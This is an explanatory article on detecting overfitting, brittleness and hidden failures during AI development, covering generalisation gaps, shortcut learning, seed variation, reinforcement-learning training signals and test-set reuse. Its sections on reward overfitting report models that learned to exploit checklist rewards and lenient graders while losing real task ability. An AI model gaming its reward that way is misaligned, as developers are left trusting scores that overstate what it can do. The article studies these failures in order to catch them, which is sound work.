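# Detecting Overfitting and Brittle Behaviour in AI Systems During Development

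## What overfitting, brittleness and edge cases are

Overfitting and brittleness are two reasons why an AI system can do worse in use than in its developers' tests. A system overfits when it fits features peculiar to the training data, the test items or the checks its developers used, so its measured performance exceeds its performance on new cases. A system is brittle when small changes that should not matter, such as a reworded question or a different image format, produce large changes in its behaviour. Edge cases are rare or extreme situations that a system should still handle. Ordinary test sets contain few of them, so both faults can go unnoticed there for a long time.

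These problems affect very different kinds of AI systems. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for an X-ray. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as a model trained on large amounts of text to perform tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. It defines an agent as an AI system that uses tools and acts on its environment, for example by creating files or delegating tasks, to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. Developers often train language models and agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks, a scoring rule assigns each attempt a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

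### Training, validation and test data

Machine learning adjusts a model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until its outputs match the answers in a set of examples. A model with enough parameters can do this by memorising the examples, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how it will perform on others. Developers therefore fit the parameters on a training set and use a separate validation set to compare versions and choose what fitting doesn't determine, such as the model's size or the length of training. They keep a test set back to estimate how the finished system will perform. The EU's AI Act makes the same division. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines validation data as data used, among other things, to prevent overfitting, and testing data as data used to evaluate a system independently before it goes on the market.

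A benchmark is a test that many developers share. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a combination of test datasets and metrics. A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score.

The generalisation gap measures how far performance on familiar data overstates performance on new data from the same source:

generalisation gap = accuracy on the data used to fit or select the system − accuracy on new data from the same source

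Suppose a team trains a model on 1,000 labelled photographs, and it then labels 980 of them (98%) correctly. On 500 new photographs from the same source, it labels 430 (86%) correctly. The difference, 12 percentage points, is the generalisation gap. Some gap is normal because the fitting process chose this model for its success on the training photographs. The textbook chapter *Generalization* explains that this makes the training error a biased estimate of the true error, and that the gap tends to grow as models become more complex or examples fewer. A fresh test set has no such bias. Its score may be too high or too low, but the University of Edinburgh's course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* point out that it is right on average, provided the items are drawn from the distribution of interest, meaning the mix of cases the team cares about.

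The notes also warn against choosing a model by the size of its gap. A model with 99% accuracy on training data and 90% on validation data has a gap of 9 points, while one with 80% and 79% has a gap of 1. The first model is still better, since it gets more new cases right.

### Why a score can fall on new data

A hypothetical model scores 90% on its test set, then 82% on a second set of cases that its developers collect some months later. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a test score is a sound estimate of performance on new data if the test data are independent of the model, the items are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. Failing any one of these conditions could produce the 8-point drop. The table gives three invented histories of the model, in which "true accuracy" means the accuracy it would reach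 on an endless supply of cases.

| Reason for the drop | Score on the test set | True accuracy, original source | True accuracy, new source | Score on the new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 90 | 86 | 86 | 82 |
| Adaptation to the test set | 90 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Change in the kind of data | 90 | 90 | 82 | 82 |

When the sets are small, chance could plausibly explain a difference in scores. With 100 cases in each set, a model whose true accuracy is 86% on both would show a difference of 8 points or more about one time in ten. With 10,000 cases in each, it practically never would. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) calculated that for a test set of 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval, the usual allowance for chance in which images are drawn, extends at most about 1 point either side of the score. This allowance also matters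 when comparing models. In its *New Report* of February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguished "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two language models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but show no significant difference once the analysis allows for how few questions there were.

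Adaptation means that the model or its developers' choices have come to depend on the test items. The team may have kept whichever version happened to do best on those items, which is adaptive overfitting, or the items may have ended up in the training data, which is contamination. Either way, the 90% score was too high from the start, even as an estimate for new cases of the original kind.

In the last history, the 90% figure was accurate, but the cases changed afterwards. Perhaps the test photographs came from studio cameras and the new ones came from phones. This is called distribution shift, and it can occur even when a system isn't overfitted.

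Recht and colleagues wrote the drop as a sum. In terms of accuracy, let S be the original test set and D the source behind it, and let S′ and D′ be the new set and its source. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The difference A(S) − A(D) combines any adaptation to the original test set with chance variation in that set. A(D) − A(D′) is the effect of the change in data. A(D′) − A(S′) is due only to chance variation in the new test set, since nobody had tuned the model to it. Only A(S) and A(S′) are observable. Large test sets can rule out chance as an explanation, but for a single model the two scores don't show how much of the remaining difference comes from adaptation and how much from the change in data.

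Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They tested many models on the new set and found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Each point of improvement on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against adaptation to the old test set as the cause of the drop, because adaptation should have made the newest models, which came after the most tuning on the old images, gain least on the new ones. The researchers also recovered the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images, and concluded that the rebuilt set was slightly harder.

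Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a reason why the new test set was harder. The team that built it had matched new images to old ones by how often human labellers accepted each image's label. Those frequencies were noisy estimates, so the matching let in images that were more difficult than they appeared. After correction, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop came from a change in the data that the team had carefully tried to avoid, so it would have been badly wrong to attribute the whole drop to overfitting.

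### Shortcut learning

A model can also pass a properly run test for the wrong reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses the word "shortcuts" for decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan that had nothing to do with the disease. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the classifier could predict the diagnosis fairly well from the hospital alone.

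Developers cannot detect such a rule with an ordinary test set. If they split the scans at random, the tokens appear in the training, validation and test sets alike, and the generalisation gap stays small. Geirhos and colleagues showed this effect with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers removed the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance. Rules based on the object's shape, its position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have fitted the training pictures, and nothing in the data indicated that the researchers wanted the network to use shape.

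"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" classifies features by where they give correct answers. Overfitting features work only on the training data. Shortcut features also work on test data from the same source, but fail when the source changes. Intended features still work when the source changes. A larger dataset may not prevent shortcuts. If most photographs of cows show grass, a million more will mostly show grass too, and a model can still use the grass to identify cows.

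### How brittleness differs from overfitting

A tester detects overfitting by comparing performance on familiar and new cases, and brittleness by comparing performance on a case before and after a semantics-preserving change, which leaves the task and its correct answer the same. For example, "What is 15% of 80?" and "Find fifteen per cent of 80" both have the answer 12, so a model that gets only one of them right is brittle on that item. *Brittlebench* (2026), a framework for measuring brittleness in language models, reports that such changes lowered performance on widely used benchmarks by up to about 21% and could account for up to half of the total variance in performance. Both figures are maxima, so they don't show how large the effect typically is.

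Overfitting and brittleness can occur separately. A language model that was never trained on any of a multiple-choice test's questions might answer them well when the options are lettered A to D and badly when they are numbered 1 to 4. If it scores just as well on new lettered questions, it has no generalisation gap, but it is brittle because a trivial change of format lowers its score. Another model might be trained on dozens of paraphrases of each of a benchmark's 500 questions. If it then answers 95% of those questions correctly in any wording but only 70% of new questions on the same subjects, it has overfitted the benchmark. A test that only reworded the old questions would not detect this.

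The faults can also occur together. A model that has memorised the exact text of its test items will often make mistakes when the text changes, and a model that relies on a shortcut may change its answer when an irrelevant cue moves.

### Edge cases, coverage and test conditions

Engineers of automated vehicles distinguish edge cases from corner cases. *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a vocabulary issued by the British standards body BSI, defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible value of a parameter, and a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more. Very low sun would be an edge case, and low sun on a flooded road at the moment a cyclist falls would be a corner case. In wider use, "edge case" covers both, as well as combinations of ordinary events, such as a customer changing address on the same day as returning a parcel. It excludes situations the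 system wasn't designed to handle, such as a farm track for a car designed for motorways.

Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations, requirements or internal model states that a test set exercises:

coverage = number of listed items that the tests exercise ÷ number of items on the list

Four kinds of weather, three kinds of road, and day or night make 24 combinations, so a test set that includes 18 of them has a coverage of 75%. This figure depends heavily on which conditions the team lists. If the team adds "roadworks" and "no roadworks", there are 48 combinations, and the same tests, none of which involved roadworks, now cover 37.5%.

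A test condition is anything that a tester holds fixed around an item but could have varied, such as the wording, the format, the language, the tools an agent may use, the software environment, or the random seed (a number that determines a program's random choices). Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that as developers give systems tools, memory and long tasks, results may depend substantially on how the evaluators configured the system and the test. They recommend that evaluation reports record the system version, the environment, the task specification and the criteria for success. Testers can't know how much a score would change under other reasonable conditions until someone varies them.

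### Why an average can hide failures

Rare cases have little effect on an average score. Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, and the model fails on all 20 that belong to one group. If it gets 95% of the other 980 right, it gives 931 correct answers and scores 93.1%. If it had handled the small group as well as the rest, it would have scored 95%. Failing on the entire group therefore lowers the score by 1.9 points, which is about the margin of error for a test set of 500 cases.

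The problem is worse when a team compares two versions. Suppose the old version scores 95% on every group, while the new one scores 97% on the common cases but fails every case in the small group, which makes up 2% of the total. The new version's overall score is 95.1%, so a team that looked only at the average would release it. A small test set may also miss the group entirely, since a random sample of 100 cases has about a 13% chance of including none of its members.

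In medical imaging, for example, a label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different from one another. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the labels did not distinguish.

Even a separate accuracy figure for each group can mislead if the outcome that matters is rare. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) lists a group of male patients with a high body-mass index for whom a model's accuracy was 0.89. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it correctly identified, was 0.10. Judging from the reported rates, only about 7 in 100 of these patients had the condition, so the model could be right about most of them by predicting that they did not have it. The sensitivity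 estimate is uncertain, at plus or minus 0.10, but even at the top of that range the model missed four in five patients with the condition.

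## Warning signs during training

A team can look for overfitting and brittleness long before the final test, because training produces measurements throughout. The team can compare errors on training and validation data, retrain the model to see whether the result changes, and, in reinforcement learning, track how the model's attempts and rewards change. Each of these checks misses some faults, and several common measurements can look normal while a model is getting worse.

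### Training and validation curves

The simplest check is to plot the model's loss during training. Loss measures the error that training tries to reduce. For classifiers and language models, it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, so confident mistakes increase it the most. At first, the loss normally falls on both the training set and the validation set. If it keeps falling on the training set but starts to rise on the validation set, the model is probably learning details of the training examples that don't help with new ones.

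Suppose that after 5 passes through the data the training loss is 0.40 and the validation loss is 0.45, and that after 20 passes they are 0.10 and 0.60. The rise in validation loss matters more here than the wider gap between the two losses, because it means the extra training made predictions on new cases worse. Many teams respond with early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the lowest validation loss.

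Validation loss can rise even as accuracy improves. For example, a classifier with two labels might give the correct label a probability of 0.6 on 80 of 100 validation cases and 0.4 on the other 20, for an accuracy of 80% and a loss of 0.59. Later in training, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on 85 cases and 0.01 on 15. Accuracy rises to 85%, but loss also rises, to 0.73, because the model is now very confident when it is wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether anyone will rely on the probabilities, so plotting both measures is useful.

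Two findings complicate early stopping. Around 2018 to 2020, researchers described "double descent", in which error on new data falls as models are made larger or trained for longer, rises near the point where the model can only just fit all its training examples, and then falls again. In the early 2020s, others trained small networks on arithmetic and saw delayed generalisation, or "grokking". Some networks answered every training problem correctly but did badly on new problems for a long time before learning to solve those too. A team can't tell from rising validation error alone whether it will fall again.

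Even a good validation curve can't rule out a shortcut, since the validation data share the training data's source.

### Disagreement between retrained models

Developers can check how much of a model's behaviour the validation score fails to capture by training the model several times and changing only the random seed, which typically sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues did this with 50 copies of a standard image classifier in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). The copies performed almost identically on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 point. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy was 19.7%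 and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The copies that did best on ordinary photographs were not reliably the best on altered ones.

D'Amour and colleagues called the cause underspecification. Many models fit the training data and do equally well on validation data, so arbitrary details such as the seed determine which one the team gets. If a shortcut instead fits the training data better than the intended rule, all the copies should learn it and fail in much the same way.

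Ten versions of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease showed a similar pattern. They differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a particular task. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The new-camera set was much smaller (287 photographs against 3,712), but a statistical test indicated that size alone was unlikely to explain the difference.

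*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports a much larger effect in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Yang and Park trained 278 of them, with different seeds, on written statements about distances and other geometric relations between cities. After this first stage, called pretraining, the models' losses were all within 5% of one another. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples with either four cities from the Americas or four from the rest of the world. The median model got 89% right on new examples of the same kinds, but accuracy on examples that mixed the two groups ranged from 7% to 50% across models.

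Pretraining loss did little to identify the better models. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30% on the mixed examples, and two of those were among the 27 with the lowest loss, about as many as a random selection of 27 would include. The task was artificial and the models were tiny, so a commercial language model may well vary less. But Yang and Park repeated one related experiment with ordinary language models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, copying internal representations from one model to another.

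Other results suggest that the random seed usually makes little difference but sometimes makes a large one. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, compared three seeds in over 3,000 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up. The gap between the highest and lowest learning scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a median of 0.02 and was at most 0.16 in 90% of combinations. It tended to be larger where accuracy was low. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models agreed less on rare words than on frequent ones. It therefore makes sense to check for disagreement between seeds on rare and difficult inputs.

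Few teams can afford to pretrain a large language model several times. Researchers can study the effect of the random seed on the 45 extra training runs that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released in *PolyPythias*, for models of up to 410 million parameters. Developers of larger models can at least repeat the fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested five fine-tuned copies of each model. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Repeating only the fine-tuning may still understate the effect of the seed, because Yang and Park found that for most of their models the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

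A team can use disagreement as a check by training several copies of a model and scoring each one on the validation set and on stress sets that resemble expected use. Suppose five copies of a classifier score between 90.9% and 91.2% on validation photographs, but 69%, 72%, 74%, 78% and 81% on 1,000 photographs taken at night. The standard deviation of the night scores is 4.8 points, while random errors on 1,000 photographs would produce at most about 1.4. The training data evidently don't determine how the model should handle night scenes, and the team should add night scenes to them. If all five copies had scored about 70%, they would more likely have shared a weakness, so agreement doesn't prove that a model behaves well. A team that keeps the copy with the best night score also begins to overfit the night photographs.

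The same copies show how large a difference between two versions has to be before it means anything. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the variation that error bars usually describe. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the standard formula for the number of runs that each version needs:

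n ≈ 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. The z values are 1.96, for a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If σ is 5 points, detecting a 5-point improvement takes about 16 runs of each version, and detecting a 3-point improvement takes about 44.

### Signals in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, so a change in its behaviour also changes its future training data. This can amplify a small fault, so developers monitor more than the reward.

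Many language-model developers use a method called GRPO, in which the model makes a group of attempts at each task and training compares their rewards. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If all four earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A falling spread of rewards within groups therefore means that learning is slowing, because the tasks have become too easy, are too hard, or draw nearly identical attempts. Some groups with identical rewards are harmless. Verma describes a mathematics model that had zero loss on 70% of its steps and still learned steadily from the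 others.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is higher when the model spreads probability more evenly across possible tokens. With two tokens, it is 0.69 if each has a 50% probability and 0.06 if the split is 99% to 1%. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy because it raises the probability of whatever has already worked. If entropy falls too far, the model stops trying alternatives. In one of Verma's runs with a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. Very high entropy means the model's output is becoming random. Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, but normal levels vary widely, and a later, healthier version of the same agent ran at roughly 0.64 to 0.73.

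KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. A common estimate is the average, over the tokens the model writes, of

log(probability under the trained model) − log(probability under the reference model)

Two identical models have a KL divergence of 0. At 0.5, Verma's suggested starting limit, the trained model typically gives its own tokens about 1.65 times the probability that the reference model would. A sudden jump in KL divergence may mean that the model has learned to exploit the reward, or that an update has gone badly wrong.

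The gradient norm is the size of the parameter change that the current batch of attempts would produce before any scaling. Spikes often come before a breakdown, so training software commonly caps the norm. A value near zero means that learning has practically stopped. For agents, developers also track the rate of unparseable outputs, such as tool calls that the surrounding software cannot read. A rising rate suggests that the model is drifting from the format it learned. If these errors are common in evaluation but absent in training, Verma attributes them to a difference in how the two set-ups format the prompt.

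According to Verma, most failed runs show trouble on such measurements 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The chapter gives thresholds but no count of runs and no rate of false alarms. The guide's case histories, from Verma's own experiments on one or a few graphics processors, offer some support, including the run in which entropy fell. Verma also estimates that reward trails the model's real ability by 50 to 100 steps, but warns that this figure may not hold on other systems. Readers can measure this lag by shifting one curve against the other until they match best. The 30-to-100-step figure is also one practitioner's experience, and a team should check it against its own failed runs before relying on it.

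### When reward rises and outside scores fall

All these signals concern the training process, which can run smoothly while the model learns the wrong thing. For one of Verma's search agents, the reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, a drop that only a separate test could reveal.

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, followed such a failure over several rounds. They trained language models to answer open-ended research questions and rewarded each answer for the share of checklist items it satisfied. The model wrote the checklists itself, and after each round the newly trained model wrote the next set. The researchers normally stopped after two or three rounds, but ran a 30-billion-parameter model through five as a stress test. They also tracked polarisation, the share of answers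 whose reward was either 0 or at least 0.99. The outside score in the table averages three benchmarks that were not used in the reward.

| Round | Average reward | Polarisation | Outside score | KL at end of round | Entropy at end of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.096 | 50.8 | 0.310 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.054 | 51.3 | 0.094 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.195 | 51.1 | 0.086 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.249 | 22.7 | 0.066 | 1.17 |
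| 5 | 0.19 | 0.767 | No usable model | 0.055 | 1.27 |

Between rounds 3 and 4, the reward rose from 0.50 to 0.66 while the outside score fell by more than half. The model now wrote fluent but off-topic answers. It had learned the format and keywords that earned reward and lost much of its ability to do the task. Polarisation had already more than tripled in round 3, when the outside score was still normal.

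Mei and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. Training should stop after round n if polarisation P_n exceeds both 0.15 and 2P_(n−1). In round 3, polarisation was 0.195, above both 0.15 and twice the previous value (0.108). The researchers devised and checked the rule after the event, on just two sizes of model, and their figures support it for only one. They report that it also stopped the 14-billion-parameter model at round 3, but that model's polarisation rose 2.4-fold from 0.026 to about 0.06, well below 0.15. Polarisation may be a useful signal, but this threshold needs testing on new runs.

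KL would have been misleading, since it fell in every round. Mei and colleagues explain that each round started from the previous round's checkpoint, and KL measured the distance from there. A model can therefore move far from the original through several small changes. Verma's use of KL depends on a fixed reference, and the guide warns that refreshing the reference weakens its link to the original model, so the two accounts are compatible. The stress test is evidence against using KL from a moving reference, but it doesn't show whether distance from the original model would have given a useful warning. Even that distance can't show whether a change is good or bad, because a model also moves when it learns something useful.

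Rewards that come from a model's own outputs, such as its confidence or the majority answer among its attempts, may be especially prone to this kind of failure. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that performance rose and then fell with every such method they tried. These rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers, which helps only while those preferences are mostly right.

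Rewards from an outside program can also overstate progress, though less dramatically. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on number puzzles with automatically checkable answers. In a comparison run, every ten steps they kept only the single strongest pattern in the accumulated changes to each weight matrix. Ordinary training earned much higher rewards on the training puzzles than the comparison run, but accuracy on test puzzles differed only marginally. Part of the extra reward seems to have come from fitting the training puzzles, which the researchers call "implicit reward overfitting".

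The discarded changes had some value, however. When Ye and colleagues removed them from five finished models, four lost about 4 points on a safety benchmark. The fifth improved, but its training had also included methods other than reinforcement learning. Their result is a reason to distrust rising training reward as a measure of progress, but not to remove every change that fails to raise the test score.

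### Telling overfitting from instability

The last two rounds of the checklist experiment failed in different ways. In round 4 the model was overfitting its reward, which was at its highest, but the gradient norm and entropy looked normal. In round 5 training broke down. One huge update at step 20 pushed the model far from its starting point. After that, its four attempts at each task were nearly identical, the gradient norm fell from about 0.15 to 0.003, and the model stopped learning. Entropy and the gradient norm are useful for detecting this kind of breakdown, but they can miss reward overfitting entirely.

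Training can also become unstable after good early results. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent on 160 programming tasks that the model had already solved at least once in four attempts. With two publicly available training recipes, the agent climbed to a reward of about 70% and then became unstable. One recipe had collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. An improved version rose steadily to 74.5% and began to collapse only at pass 42. Overfitting can't explain these losses, because the agent was getting worse at the tasks it was training on.

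Liu and colleagues used deliberate overfitting as a test. A sound recipe should be able to learn 160 solvable tasks and keep them. They explain the danger with two rates: in each period the agent learns a fraction g of the tasks it can't yet do and loses a fraction d of those it can. The share it has mastered, m, stops growing when gains equal losses:

g(1 − m) = dm, so m = g ÷ (g + d)

If g is 9% and d is 1%, progress stops at 90%, and more data won't raise that limit. The team traced the losses to several faults, including that the agent was earning reward for malformed tool calls that the surrounding software had repaired, and that the programs generating attempts calculated slightly different probabilities from the program updating the model. After the team fixed these and other faults, reward averaged 95.8% over passes 200 to 230. Passing this test shows only that training is stable,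 because a model can pass it by memorising.

A team can distinguish the main possibilities by measuring the reward on training tasks, the same reward on new tasks, and an independent score on those new tasks that plays no part in training.

| Reward on training tasks | Reward on new tasks | Independent score on new tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Flat or falling | Flat or falling | Overfitting to the training tasks |
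| Rising | Rising | Falling | Overfitting to the reward |
| Rises, then collapses | Collapses | Collapses | Unstable training |
| Flat, with equal rewards in most groups | Flat | Flat | Too little to learn from |

The independent score must come from enough test cases. Verma at first judged checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of around 16 points. One checkpoint's score fell from 66.7% to 55.6% when the test grew to 500 questions.

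### Held-out environments

New tasks can't reveal every kind of overfitting if they run in the training environment. An agent's environment includes its tools, the software it works in, the harness (the program that passes it tasks and carries out its tool calls) and the grader. An agent may adapt to quirks in any of these, and new tasks in the same environment will have the same quirks.

Liu and colleagues found two ways this could happen. On the training paths of several public frameworks, the software that reads tool calls still carried out most of the 13 kinds of malformed output they tried. An agent could learn to write such calls, score well on new tasks with the same software, and fail as soon as it met a stricter program. The graders were also lenient, giving full reward to a plausible but wrong solution on 5,351 of 17,861 programming tasks whose tests had passed a basic check. New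 tasks from the same collections probably have equally weak tests, so an agent that learned to write such solutions could still appear to be improving.

Scores can change with the test environment. Mei and colleagues tested one model with stored search results, as in their main experiments, and then with live web search. Its score fell from 72.6 to 65.8 on one research benchmark and from 39.9 to 31.7 on another. They regard the results as consistent because the model did well on much the same benchmarks in both settings. Liu and colleagues note that a rival coding agent, FrogNano, scored 61.5% in its developers' main report and 56.4% under a different harness. Neither drop proves overfitting, because live search may return less relevant pages and one harness may be harder to use than another.

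To allow for such differences, a team can test the model in both environments before and after training. Suppose it scores 50% in the training environment and 46% in a second one before training, then 70% and 55% afterwards. It has gained 20 points in the first and 9 in the second. This 11-point difference in gains is much better evidence that the model has adapted to its training environment than the final 15-point gap, because 4 points of that gap existed before training. Ideally, the second environment has a different harness, different tools and a separately written grader. If the team consults scores from the second environment during training, that environment becomes part of development, so at least one more should stay unused until the system is finished.

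## Choosing between versions on the same test set

A test set gives a fair measure only while nobody uses its scores to decide what to build. In practice, teams score many versions on the same items, keep the best one and use the results to plan the next. This leads to adaptive overfitting, which can make the chosen version's score too high even if the training data isn't contaminated.

### How selection inflates a score

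A version's score is its true accuracy plus an error that depends on which items are in the test set. For a single version chosen in advance, that error averages zero. But when a team keeps the highest scorer of several versions, it selects for lucky errors as well as accuracy, so the score it reports is too high on average.

Suppose a team has 100 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them on 500 items. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one score, is

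√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8 points

Most of the scores will fall between 76% and 84%. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above zero, so the top version will score about 84.5%, which is 4.5 points too high. On new items it will get about 80% right, like the others. The table gives the average inflation, in points, for other numbers of equally good versions and test items.

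| Versions compared | 500 items | 5,000 items | 50,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Versions usually differ in quality, so selection also tends to pick a better one. If the true accuracies of the 100 versions vary with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the winner's score on 500 items will be about 6.3 points above the average version's true accuracy, and roughly half of that lead will be real.

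Real versions of one model also tend to fail on the same hard items. If the test set happens to contain many of these, all the scores fall together, which doesn't help any version win. Only the part of the error that differs between versions inflates the winner's score. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Two versions with 80% accuracy and independent errors would be both right or both wrong on 68% of items. If they match on 92% of items instead, ρ is 0.75, and the inflation in the example halves to about 2.2 points.

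### How large the error can become

The worst case depends on whether the team fixes its versions in advance. If it chooses k versions before seeing any scores on n items, the probability that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

The largest likely error in the scores grows roughly as √(log k ÷ n), where k is the number of versions and n is the number of test items. With 500 items, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 9.1 percentage points of its true value for 100 versions, and within 11.4 points for 10,000.

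When the team designs each version after seeing earlier scores, the error can grow as fast as √(k ÷ n). Going from 100 versions to 10,000 multiplies the first rate by 1.4 and the second by 10.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that reaches the faster rate on a test with two possible labels. The attacker submits k lists of random labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then submits the majority vote of the kept lists on each item. Each kept list is only slightly better than chance on these items, but the vote combines their advantages. With 4,000 items and 1,000 random lists, the vote scores about 61% on the test but 50% on new items. The best single list would score about 52.6% on the test.

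No honest team submits random labels, but Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) note in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the attack resembles combining a selection of models into one, which is ordinary practice.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who innocently makes a similar mistake. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and a holdout set of another 10,000. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a randomly chosen label. The analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a threshold in both, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest training correlations. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could average better than 50% on new data. Comparing the two scores would not have revealed the overfitting,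 because the analyst had used the holdout set both to choose the attributes and to test the classifier.

### Two ways to limit feedback

Two algorithms from 2015 protect a test set by revealing less about it. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, which they named Thresholdout, takes as inputs a training set, a holdout set, a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. It then handles each model as follows:

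1. If B has run out, give no answer.
2. Compute the model's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two scores differ by no more than T, give the training score as the output.
4. If they differ by more than T, give the holdout score plus a little random noise, and reduce B by 1.

The algorithm also adds random noise to the threshold. Suppose T is 4 points. If a model scores 91% in training and 89% on the holdout set, the algorithm will usually answer 91%, which gives the team almost no information about the holdout items. If a model scores 97% and 90%, the algorithm will usually give an answer close to 90%, and the budget falls by 1. The drawback is that an answer can be wrong by about T. In the simulation with random labels, the algorithm prevented the analyst from overfitting the holdout set. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still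 found a good classifier.

Hardt (2015) writes in *The reusable holdout* that the number of permitted uses grows roughly as the square of the number of holdout items. In the formal result, this limit applies to the budget, which is used up by questions that reveal overfitting, so the algorithm can answer far more questions if few of them do. Large neural networks may get nearly all their training items right, and almost every question would then use up some budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the training score is only a first estimate and that their proof allows others, so a team could use the score on a separate validation set instead. Their simulation succeeded with a smaller threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so the full guarantee doesn't apply to it.

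Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where a public leaderboard shows each team's best result. Its inputs are a step size η and a test set with hidden labels. It stores the lowest error rate so far as R, which starts at infinity.

1. Compute the error rate r of the new submission on the test set.
2. If r is below R − η, replace R with r, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise leave R unchanged.
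3. Give R as the output.

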